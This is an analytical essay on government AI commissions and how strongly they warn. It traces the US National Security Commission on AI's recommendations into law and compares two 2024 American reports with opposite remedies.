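# How government AI commissions express alarm, and what became of their recommendations

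## What AI commissions do and how their warnings can be compared

An AI commission, broadly defined, is any body that a government or parliament asks to study artificial intelligence and report back. Since 2018 the United States, France, Sweden, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Australia, India and the state of California have used such bodies, and governments have jointly set up two international scientific panels. Their instructions differ, but most must advise on how worried a government should be about AI and what it should do. They write reports but do not pass laws or spend public money, so what happens next depends on other people.

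Some commissions have warned of military defeat or human extinction, others of slow economic growth, and a few have concluded that existing law is mostly adequate. Governments turned some of their recommendations into law within months and did not act on others. Testing whether the strength of a warning affected a report's success begins with identifying who issued the warning and to whom.

### Five kinds of body

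| Kind | Who appoints it | Who must reply | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission | Office-holders whom the founding law names | Usually nobody | Yes |
| Parliamentary committee | The parliament, from its own members | The government, by rule or convention | Yes |
| Government-appointed expert group | A minister, president, governor or agency | Usually nobody | Yes, within its mandate |
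| International scientific panel | Governments jointly, or a chair they choose | Nobody | Normally no |
| Contracted study | A department, which hires an outside firm or institute | Nobody | If the contract asks for it |

The US Congress has created 174 statutory commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). All were temporary and reported to Congress, and members of Congress helped choose the commissioners. Most studied a policy problem or investigated an event and could only advise; the others commemorated a person, group or event. The main AI example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law. According to a press release among the court exhibits of the privacy group EPIC (2020), the secretaries of defense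 and commerce chose some of its members, and senior Republicans and Democrats on the armed services, commerce and intelligence committees chose the rest.

Spreading the appointments in this way gives both parties some reason to trust the result, but nobody has to act on it, and in most cases Congress need not respond. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service suspect that legislators sometimes want it that way, because a commission lets them take credit for addressing a hard subject without taking a position on it. Congress can give a commission far more power than any AI commission has had. For military base closures, it agreed that a commission's list, once approved by the president, would take effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the whole list.

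A parliamentary committee has a stronger claim to a government reply than a statutory commission does. The British government is expected to reply to a Commons select committee within two months of a report's publication, according to the UK Parliament's note *Government response to the decision made by the Home Affairs Committee*. This deadline is a convention, and departments miss it. In an exchange in Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*, a committee chair complained that the health department's reply was already two months overdue. Still, most statutory commissions don't get even a late reply that addresses each recommendation.

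Expert groups answer to whoever set them up. Congress can require one by law. The U.S. Code's section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, for example, requires the secretary of commerce to establish the committee of that name. But such groups typically report only to the president or an agency head. A sponsor who writes the questions and picks the members has some influence over the answers, so the sponsor's later agreement with them is not fully independent.

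International scientific panels work under a stricter rule. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal as "policy-relevant" but "policy-neutral". Scientists inform the decisions governments face without recommending what to decide, which protects their credibility and keeps them out of disputes between states. Governments may still shape the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the best-known model, representatives of 195 states approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The full process takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. The first international report on AI safety, which the British government commissioned in 2023 with the support of other states, instead left full editorial control with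 its chair.

In a contracted study, a department pays a company or institute to answer set questions. It may then publish the result, ignore it or disown it. Newspapers can still call the study a government report, so its warning may appear to have more official backing than it has.

### How strong a warning should be

All of these commissions risk being ignored by officials if they warn too softly, and being believed less next time if they warn too loudly and events prove them wrong. Their alarm can concern how serious a danger is, how likely it is, or how soon it could arrive, and an author can express alarm about one of these without the others.

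There is experimental evidence that false alarms reduce trust in warnings, though the effect looks modest. PreventionWeb describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants had virtual earnings at stake and received forecasts of freezing weather. False alarms led them to trust the warnings less and make worse decisions. *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2015) reports that the researchers called this only a "subtle" contributor to people ignoring advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance more than reducing the number of false alarms did. This is mildly good news for commissions, because they can say how sure they are of their forecasts even though they can't make them come true.

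A commission tends to issue one large forecast and disband, so its readers can't learn how reliable it is the way users of daily weather forecasts can. Rode and Fischbeck argue in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021) that forecasters who want people to believe their big predictions must first show that they can get small ones right. Few commissions last long enough to do this, so they rely on their members' careers for credibility. A false alarm then damages the credibility of those members and of the next commission.

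Fear of looking like an alarmist can also silence people who ought to speak. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, people imagined themselves as experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a virus that would kill millions, and who could recommend a $10 billion vaccine programme. Even if the virus would kill only one million people, a 5 per cent chance of it means 50,000 expected deaths, so the warning is easy to defend. Yet in 95 cases out of 100 no virus comes, and the expert seems to have wasted the money. Participants were less willing to give the warning publicly (4.56 on a seven-point scale) than anonymously (5.25). In another study, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning of an unlikely, severe AI risk than of a likely, moderate one. All of them were responding to imagined situations, and experts under real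 pressure may behave differently. The reluctance was greater among people who would be the only one warning, which is a point in favour of commissions, because their members share the blame.

Forecasters call a set of forecasts well calibrated when its strength is right, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply. If ten independent events each have exactly a 70 per cent chance, about seven should happen, and the number will be between five and nine some 92 per cent of the time. Forecasts of rare dangers are much harder to check. If twenty unrelated disasters each have a 5 per cent chance, one should happen on average, but more than a third of the time none will. Katja Grace, on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet, therefore wants people to collect and score long track records, and to stop denouncing a warning whenever the danger fails to arrive.

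Hardly any commission's report can be scored this way. Most use "could" or "may" without giving a probability, and many give no date. The central danger is often a single event, which cannot show whether a forecast of 70 per cent was right. Definitions also vary between reports. For example, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, does not mean quite the same thing in each one. Most warnings also describe what will happen unless the government acts. If it acts and the harm does not occur, the commission can say that the action worked, and its critics can say that there was never any danger.

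Readers can still judge calibration in a looser sense, by comparing the strength of a warning with the evidence its authors had when they wrote it. This comparison does not settle when to act. Early action may be needless or wrong, and waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Writers on AI policy call this the evidence dilemma.

### What to compare

Reports as different as a Swedish one on competitiveness and an American one on catastrophe can be compared on five features: the danger described, the deadline given, the historical comparison used, the treatment of uncertainty and dissent, and the size of the request.

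Which danger a report puts first is largely a matter of framing, meaning the choice of which problem, cause and remedy to lead with, and in what words. Two framings recur in AI reports. In race framing, the main danger is falling behind a rival country, and in harm framing it is what AI systems, or people using them, may do. The choice matters because each framing usually implies a remedy. A government that believes it is losing a race will look for money, chips and engineers, while one that fears harm will consider tests, legal duties and perhaps bans.

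Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, found this pairing of diagnosis and remedy in three manifesto-style texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, wants strict global limits. The investor Marc Andreessen, who sees stagnation as the enemy, wants regulators out of the way. The Distributed AI Research Institute starts from harm to marginalised communities and wants them to have the power to refuse a system. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such narratives can narrow the range of policies that governments consider. Their sample has one text per camp and no government decisions, so it supports the pairing within the texts more firmly than the effect on policy. Only the record of particular reports can show whether a government that accepts a diagnosis also adopts its remedy.

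A near deadline gives the government a reason to budget for a response this year. It also puts commission members at risk of being seen to be wrong, since the date can pass uneventfully while they are still in public life. A distant date is safer for them but makes it easier for ministers to postpone action. If a warning has no date, nobody can show that its timing was wrong, and officials have no particular reason to start.

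Historical comparisons strongly influence how readers respond, because the authors are usually warning of something nobody has seen. If a report compares AI to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, readers naturally think of spending money to catch up. If it compares AI to nuclear weapons, they start thinking of inspections and treaties. Because the comparison implies a response, it matters whether the authors say where the likeness stops.

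The closest thing to evidence of calibration in a commission's report is how it handles doubt. Careful commissions separate what researchers have established from what members suspect, and they publish disagreements. Pouget and colleagues note that Ireland's representative on the expert panel for the first international AI safety report recorded a concern that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Such a dissent weakens a report somewhat, but it shows readers how far the members agreed. Unanimity is harder to interpret, because the members may have agreed or may have cut whatever they could not agree on.

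The last point of comparison is the size of the request, in money, staff, legal powers or prohibitions. A large request suggests that the commission is serious, and it gives a finance ministry more to refuse. If a commission warns of catastrophe and then asks only for further study, either the warning or the request is out of proportion. Differences in size also distort counts of adopted recommendations, because a commission that asks for fifty things departments already planned to do will look far more influential than one that asks for a new regulator and gets half of what it requested.

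### From acceptance to effect

Adoption has four stages. First, a government says it accepts a recommendation. Then the government or the legislature enacts or funds it, officials carry it out, and later governments keep or reverse it. A recommendation can stall at any stage, and it can skip the first, as when legislators enact something that ministers had rejected.

Suppose a commission recommends an AI incident office with forty staff and the legal power to demand records from companies. The minister replies "accepted", and adds that the government will publish guidance encouraging companies to report incidents. Anyone counting accepted recommendations would record a success, even though there is no office and no company has to hand over records.

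A government can accept a recommendation without carrying it out. A House of Lords committee on public inquiries proposed that a new committee of Parliament should scrutinise ministers' decisions not to hold an inquiry. The UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) marks this proposal "accept", but then says the matter is one for Parliament and promises guidance. An earlier Lords committee made 33 recommendations about inquiries in 2014. Ministers accepted 19 and undertook to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" (Parallel Parliament, 2014). In 2025 the later committee's chair, Lord Norton, told the House that as far as its members could tell the government had implemented none (Hansard, *Public Inquiries*, 2025). *Public Inquiries and their Recommendations*, by the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, puts the figure at one, a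 central unit for passing on experience that an expert witness to the committee had not heard of. Even on the higher count, ministers accepted 58 per cent of the recommendations and implemented 3 per cent. These recommendations concerned inquiries, but AI committees in Britain send theirs to the same government. Norton explained that an inquiry ceases to exist once it has reported, and nobody has the job of checking what followed, which is also true of most temporary commissions.

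Suppose that, in the invented case, parliament passes a law two years later creating the incident office, with its forty staff and its power to demand records. The commission's report may have caused the law, as its members will say, but a close match between the recommendation and the law doesn't prove it. The ministry may have had a draft before the commission first met, and the members, having heard from officials, may have recommended what they knew was coming. A serious accident the previous winter may have made some such law inevitable; political scientists who study commissions give crises a large role. Or a neighbouring country may have passed a similar law that the big companies already obeyed. In any of these cases, the law would have passed without the report.

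The commission's claim to have influenced a provision is stronger if the provision appears in no earlier bill or plan, if the drafters say they took it from the commission, or if a minister who had opposed the idea changed position soon after publication. Even then, the evidence supports crediting the recommendation but doesn't show that the alarm around it made a difference. A calmer report with the same recommendation might have done just as well, and governments don't test this.

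## The US National Security Commission on AI and the fear of falling behind China

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the commission whose influence is easiest to trace, because its staff wrote draft laws as well as arguments. Congress created it in the defence act of August 2018 and asked it how to "advance the development" of AI for national security. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the act's list of subjects to cover began with national competitiveness and ways to keep a technological advantage, with military risks and ethics further down. The fear of falling behind a rival was therefore partly in the assignment before any members were chosen.

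Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the commerce department one, according to the Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four competing cloud computing companies each had one member: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz directed research at Microsoft. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, an investment fund backed by the CIA, and Gilman Louie had headed it before him. The other members were Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory; Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator; José-Marie Griffiths, a university president; Kenneth Ford and William Mark, who worked at research institutes;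 Jason Matheny, who had managed intelligence research for the government; and Katharina McFarland, who had managed military procurement for it.

The commissioners started work in the spring of 2019 and published a first report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and memos in between. The final report, which they approved on 1 March 2021, ran to 756 pages. Sixteen chapters gave the conclusions, and "blueprints" turned nearly all of them into steps for named departments. The commissioners counted openness among their principles, and they streamed five public meetings and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment, though some of this openness came by court order. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how EPIC, where Winters was a lawyer, sued after the commission had failed to act on its requests for a year, and how a judge told the commission to open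 its meetings and records.

### How the commissioners worded the warning

Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The evidence was strong on defence but weaker on competing. The commission's business members had watched departments adopt AI slowly, and within weeks Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, conceded that an integrated fighting force driven by AI "still eludes us", as Defense Daily reported. But Schmidt told the meeting that approved the report that his concern was "that we are ahead but that they are catching up", according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). His two statements are consistent only if "America" means the federal government, which was slow to buy and use AI, and excludes the American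 companies that led in building it.

In their letter, Schmidt and Work said only that they took seriously China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. The commissioners went further in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary*, crediting China with "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in the next decade "if current trends do not change". This is still a claim about what China could do, with no probability attached. It is also hard to prove wrong, since any serious American response would count as a change of trend. The commissioners also warned that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster.

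The nearer date, 2025, was the target for making the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies "AI-ready", with shared digital infrastructure, staff who could use it and quicker ways of buying it. The commissioners presumably chose a deadline four years away because it was close enough to affect the next budget. But they left the Pentagon to set the performance goals that would show whether it was ready, so they gave outsiders no standard for judging whether it had met the deadline.

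The commissioners were ambivalent about historical comparisons. They began the executive summary by saying that no comfortable comparison existed and that the contest was unlike the race to the moon. They then asked for a second National Defense Education Act, following the one Congress passed in 1958 in response to Sputnik, and for a White House council modeled on the National Security Council of the early Cold War. To defend the cost, Schmidt and Work cited Eisenhower's interstate highways, a commitment of $10 billion in 1956, or $96 billion in 2021 money. All of these precedents involve the government building something or spending money, and none is an arms-control treaty from the same decades.

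Schmidt and Work admitted that "much remains to be learned" about what AI can do. They treated this as a reason to move quickly, using Henry Kissinger's remark that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least. They thus resolved the evidence dilemma in favour of acting early. That choice is defensible, but to judge the report's calibration, a reader would need to know what finding would have led the commissioners to ask for less. On money, they allowed only for the possibility that they had asked for too little: "If anything, this report underplays the investments America will need to make." They reported "consensus on critical points" but did not say where members had differed.

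### Testing and civil liberties

Two of the sixteen chapters moderate the call for speed. In the seventh, on testing, the commissioners reasoned that if AI systems often fail, or behave unpredictably in ways that do serious damage, commanders will not adopt them and Congress will not fund them. On this view, the country needs safe AI to win, so safety does not conflict with speed. They wanted better testing in the Pentagon, more research on securing AI systems, and a senior official responsible for AI in every agency critical to national security. In the eighth chapter, they asked for public information about how agencies use AI, and for due process and redress for people affected by government decisions. Schmidt and Work also tied civil liberties to the competition with China, calling its domestic use of AI a "chilling precedent".

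The two chapters together come to $22.7 million a year in NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix that prices each request. The table also lists $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 and $8 billion for military AI research, which apparently make up the $40 billion that Schmidt and Work mention in their letter. The commissioners asked for about six cents for these safeguards for every $100 of research money. The comparison is a little unfair, because appointing officials costs less than equipping laboratories, and some money for testing is elsewhere in the table, including $25 million for the government's standards institute.

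Privacy advocates objected more to the lack of prohibitions than to the price. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) credited the commission with proposing risk assessments, an independent auditor and a stronger oversight board, but noted that it proposed no binding limits on how the government may use AI. The commissioners wanted a new task force to examine what the law on such limits should be. John Davisson of EPIC argued in Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021) that this put off the decision.

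The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that properly tested ones could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorised their use. But they wanted the United States to state publicly that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. This is one of the few places where they treated China as a possible partner in reducing a shared danger.

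### How the commission got its proposals into law

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* came out in March 2020, a year before the final report. The president had just submitted his budget request, and Congress was deciding what to authorise and spend for the following year. The commissioners openly gave this timing as a reason for not waiting. They also fitted their requests to budget rules. Most of the defence proposals moved money within the Pentagon's existing total, and only the civilian proposals needed an increase.

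The commission supplied draft legislation with each round of proposals. It attached the text and a chart of costs to the March 2020 memo and to NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations*, and added draft executive orders with the final report. Legislators could therefore introduce a proposal without finding someone to write it or working out which department should pay. The funding table includes items as small as $1 million in grants for small firms to take part in setting international technical standards. *How Google's former CEO Eric Schmidt helped write A.I. laws in Washington* (Javers, 2022) reports that Schmidt later described offering Congress "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass" as an idea that had never occurred to him before. It also found that Congress had enacted some of the sections word for word. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which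 Congress set up in the same 2018 act to study cyber defence, also provided draft bills.

The commission then lobbied for its recommendations, a process its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, called "socializing" them. Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reported that, while Congress was settling the final text of the defense act in 2020, the commission urged it to keep provisions for university research and for a steering committee of Pentagon and intelligence officials. After publishing its final report, the commission kept its staff for another seven months. Bajraktari's team met the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, and commissioners testified to a House subcommittee. They wanted to get what Bajraktari called the "low-hanging fruit" into the next defense act and to persuade the White House to take up the bigger changes. Schmidt said that a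 parallel team had worked on the secret annexes to national security bills with similar results, but people without a clearance cannot check this.

The commission closed on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit that a Schmidt family fund pays for. Bajraktari became its chief executive, and more than a dozen of the commission's staff followed him. Work joined its board of advisers, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had appointed Schmidt to the commission. Schmidt thus solved the problem of follow-up that Lord Norton saw in British inquiries, but with his own money, so a private organisation took over a public commission's agenda. SCSP and the chipmaker Nvidia have since named the members of a joint task force on AI and jobs (SCSP 2026).

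### Nineteen recommendations and "190 laws"

The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021) reported an often-repeated figure, that Congress had enshrined the commission's recommendations "in over 190 laws" that year, and cited Wired as its source. The Wired article as reposted doesn't contain that number, and it cannot be a count of laws, because the infrastructure act that President Biden signed in mid-November 2021 was only the 58th public law of that Congress on any subject. Most likely, somebody counted bills. Members of Congress introduce far more bills than they pass, and in September 2021 the commission tweeted that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills", saying only that some were already law.

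The better-supported figure is 19. The commission's spokesperson, Tara Rigler, told The Batch that lawmakers had put 19 of its recommendations into the defence act for fiscal year 2021. ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* quotes the commission's closing statement, which gives the number as "over 19". This is the commission's own count, but parts of it are easy to confirm. In March 2020 the commissioners had asked the Pentagon to test recruits for computational thinking and to teach its personnel officers about AI, and the act included both ideas. They had also asked that the head of the Joint AI Center report to the secretary of defense, and Congress settled on the deputy secretary. Because these provisions are so specific and followed the commission's published draft within a year, it is reasonable to credit the commission with them.

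The act became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the commissioners published the sentence about America being unprepared. The report's most famous language therefore could not have produced the best-documented successes, most of which were modest changes in how the Pentagon hires, trains and reports. The commissioners had already written about winning a competition in earlier memos, though, so the race framing was there from the start.

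Javers wrote in October 2022 that the defence act for 2023 "included" $75 million for carrying out the commission's recommendations, but Biden did not sign the act until December, so the figure must have come from a draft. Schmidt said in September 2021 that one bill had been "modified by $200 billion" thanks to his staff, but that bill was still moving through Congress.

### What became of the larger requests

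The bigger proposals had more varied fortunes. The sums here are those that NSCAI requested.

| Recommendation | Sum requested | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $32 billion a year by 2026 | Funded at a much lower level |
| Digital Service Academy | $40 million to start | Proposed |
| White House technology council | $2 million a year | Bill introduced |
| Chip manufacturing and research | About $34 billion in all | Funded and begun; part of the research later reversed |
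| Export controls on chipmaking equipment | None | In force from 2022 |
| Military readiness by 2025 | $8 billion a year for research, plus smaller items | Partly enacted |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | None | Affirmed jointly with China in 2024 |

Cost explains little of this. The technology council, which the vice president would have chaired, was among the cheapest items in the table and the first that Schmidt and Work listed in their letter. C4ISRNET's *Lawmakers propose technology competitiveness council to champion US innovation* (2022) reported that four House members introduced a bill to create it in June 2022. Bajraktari was still asking senators for the council in 2023, in *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*. A likely reason for the delay is that a new council takes authority from existing White House offices, whose heads have direct access to the president, and Congress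 cannot easily make a president listen to the council.

The academy was meant to be an accredited university that trained technologists for the civil service, much as West Point trains officers. Commissioners said in March 2021 that Congress was interested. Two years later, Bajraktari's list no longer included the academy. Under talent, he asked for more visas for skilled workers, guidelines for AI in classrooms and a commission on automation.

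The government agreed with the commission's recommendation to increase AI research funding but left most of it undone. In 2020 the commissioners asked Congress to double civilian AI research immediately, from about $1 billion to $2 billion. President Trump's budget already called for doubling it by 2022, so they were mainly asking for the increase to come sooner. In the final report they proposed doubling it every year until it reached $32 billion. The Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for 2022, as Winters notes, which is less than the first step in that plan, and in 2023 Bajraktari repeated the request for $32 billion. The commissioners had more success with their proposal for a task force and a pilot for a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. Congress ordered the task force in the 2021 defence act, and the National Science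 Foundation began a pilot in January 2024.

The commission's most expensive success was in chips. Schmidt and Work pointed out that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They wanted perhaps $35 billion to rebuild the American industry, and the commission also urged Congress to give manufacturers a 40 per cent tax credit, according to Lincoln Network's *Final recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*. In July 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with $52 billion for manufacturing and research and a 25 per cent tax credit. It is hard to say how much the commission contributed to the act's passage. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act*, a hostile but detailed account, traces Schmidt's involvement from consultations with Senator Chuck Schumer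 in 2019 through letters, panels and opinion articles to the final vote. Senator Michael Bennet said that his amendments drew on the commission's recommendations, which makes a claim of influence credible. But a chip shortage was halting car production at the time, and because voters could see its effects at car dealers, it would have helped any chip bill. Schmidt and Work themselves cited one American company's estimated loss of $2.5 billion.

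Part of that success has since been reversed. The commissioners had asked for a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities would share research facilities. Congress authorised it in the 2021 defence act and funded it through the CHIPS Act, and the commerce department chose a new non-profit company, Natcast, to run it. In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary in Trump's second administration, declared the agreement with Natcast invalid and took back about $7.4 billion. The centre was already being built, but it lacked a sponsor in the new administration. A 2022 count of enacted recommendations would have missed this reversal.

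### From the commission to the chip export controls

The commission asked the government to work with allies to control exports of advanced chipmaking equipment, and to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips. In October 2022 the commerce department went further by restricting sales to China of both the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It acted alone, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023.

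The clearest link between the report and the rules is personnel. Matheny, one of the commissioners, joined Biden's White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Chris McGuire, who had been on the commission's staff, was an adviser on international security there, according to the Tech Transparency Project. Both could press the commission's view from inside the government. But before the commission reported, the first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale of the most advanced lithography machines to China. The commission therefore seems to have given an existing policy a fuller rationale and some of the officials who later worked on it.

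These rules have changed too. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which was more powerful than any the controls had allowed, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

The commissioners came closer to getting what they wanted on nuclear weapons, though only in words. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. No public evidence shows that the commission's request led to this, and it was already US policy.

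### The commissioners' interests

Critics objected partly to Schmidt's financial interests in AI. Javers counted more than 50 AI investments by Schmidt, or by funds and other bodies tied to him, during his time as chairman. His first direct investment, in a logistics start-up, came five months after his appointment. "It's absolutely a conflict of interest," said Walter Shaub, a former director of the US Office of Government Ethics, who added that it was technically legal. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules, and people close to him said he had disclosed the investments to the government in a confidential filing. EPIC's lawsuit later forced the release of commissioners' ethics forms, but the details of their holdings were blacked out.

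The other members from industry raised a similar problem. The commission proposed a Pentagon platform for AI projects that would draw on a pool of approved cloud companies, and four such companies had an executive on the commission. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a former Google employee who had helped organise protests against the company's Pentagon work, called the commission "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body". Bajraktari answered that most of the 15 members came from outside the technology industry, that legislators and agencies had picked them, and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics. His first point is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection that some members with a stake in the proposals helped decide on them.

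Horvitz took that objection more seriously than most. He said during the vote that he had abstained from developing the recommendations on relations between government and the private sector, to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest. Defense One reported no other abstentions. His abstention shows that a member could step aside without much harm to the work, which makes it harder to excuse members who had similar interests and did not step aside.

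Chinese surveillance and the concentration of chipmaking near China's coast were real, so the commissioners' financial interests do not make the warning false. Some of the proposals also went against the big companies' interests, such as the shared computing resource for academics who could not afford the companies' prices. Schmidt's own interests were mixed. In 2019, while he was warning about Chinese AI, his private foundation put $17 million into an investment that Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts among his ties to that industry. The conflict of interest is a stronger reason to doubt the remedy than the diagnosis. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who runs the watchdog Tech Inquiry, told Javers that a technology billionaire will respond to any framing by asking for more money for his investments. That is too sweeping, but the commissioners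 did ask for billions to develop AI and left the question of legal limits to others.

Other critics thought the race framing could do harm. According to The Batch, they feared that promoting military AI would set off an arms race like the nuclear one. The commissioners' proposals for talks with rivals about crisis stability partly address this concern, but they are a small part of a strategy presented as a plan for "winning".

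The commission gave official standing to an idea that others already held. Among the documents EPIC obtained was a presentation by an outside group that described American AI policy as direct competition with China. In February 2021 Schmidt told a House committee that Chinese leadership in key technologies was "a national crisis". The following year the sponsors of the technology council bill also warned of falling behind, and a few months later the commission's former staff warned that the United States could lose without dramatic action, according to SCSP's *Special Competitive Studies Project Releases First Report* (2022). In 2024 a separate congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI. A legislator who encountered all these warnings might have thought they came from independent sources, but Schmidt's commission and SCSP shared a chairman and much of their staff.

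### The dated claims in late 2026

The commissioners' ten-year forecast about China runs until 2031, so it is still open. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available AI models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Schmidt told the approval meeting that America was ahead and China was catching up, which fits this evidence better than the claim that America was not prepared to compete. Supporters can reply that the country stayed ahead because it heeded the warning. The export controls give this argument some support, since they made it harder for Chinese companies to buy the chips that large models depend on. The research plan gives it very little, because Congress never funded the plan at close to the scale the commissioners said was necessary, and American companies kept their lead anyway.

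The 2025 deadline has passed, but it is harder to judge whether the armed forces became "AI-ready", because the commissioners never fixed a definition of the term. Defense Daily reported that the House armed services committee put readiness goals into its draft of the next defence act on the commission's recommendation. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into a larger office with authority over data as well as AI. The commission's successor, SCSP, has since chosen new dates, describing 2025 to 2030 as "the critical window" in *What We Do*.

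## Two American reports of 2024 that used the strongest language

The 2021 commission warned that America could lose its lead in AI to China. Three years later, two reports written for the American government expressed extreme alarm but recommended opposite policies. In March 2024 Gladstone AI, a small company hired by the State Department, warned that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten human survival. It proposed a licensing agency and limits on the computing power used to train AI. That November a congressional commission proposed that the government race to build AGI first. The commission wanted a programme like the wartime one that built the atomic bomb, while Gladstone wanted something like the inspections and controls that came afterwards.

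### A Manhattan Project for AGI

All 12 commissioners voted for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They made 32 recommendations, marked ten as the most important and put AGI at the top. Congress created the commission in October 2000 to report every year on what trade with China means for national security. Unlike a temporary commission, it can repeat a recommendation that Congress has ignored. Its mandate also strongly influences how it frames AI, since people whose job is to study a rival tend to see a new technology as something the rival may get first.

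The commission's *Recommendations*, an online list, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the executive branch to have the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority for industrial orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The list named no sum, date or agency to run the programme.

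The definition of AGI is also a problem, because it sets two standards. The members describe systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add that these would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task" (the printed report has "surpass", presumably the intended word). An AI system that did every kind of mental work as well as a competent professional would meet the first standard, but to meet the second it would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiating. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article published in the newsletter Obsolete on the day of the report, pointed out that it wasn't clear what achieving such a goal would mean. The managers of the Manhattan Project could test a bomb to see whether they had succeeded, whereas the managers of an AGI programme with this definition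 could declare success years early or never, depending on which standard they applied.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained the comparison in an interview with Axios early in 2025. He said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme were both contracts with industry, and that the executive branch could work out the contracts for AGI. On this reading, the comparison is mostly about scale, which AI companies already had. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper by an analyst on the commission's staff, cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025. The recommendation gave no sum, so Congress could not tell what federal money would add.

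### What the report shows about China

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the commission's annual report that contains the commissioners' evidence on AI, reports that China was having "mixed success" in AI and that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models. Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Alibaba's chairman said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind in AI.

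The view that China was catching up had better support. By June 2024 some analysts thought the best Chinese models matched GPT-4 by certain measures. China's share of the world's top 2 per cent of AI researchers had risen from under 3 per cent in 2019 to 12 per cent in 2022, while the American share had fallen from 65 to 57 per cent. The Chinese government had said in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

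A country can want to lead in AI without racing to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Obsolete found only a handful of references to AGI in the 793-page report, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Reuters published Helberg's claim without challenging it, and far more people will have read that story than the report.

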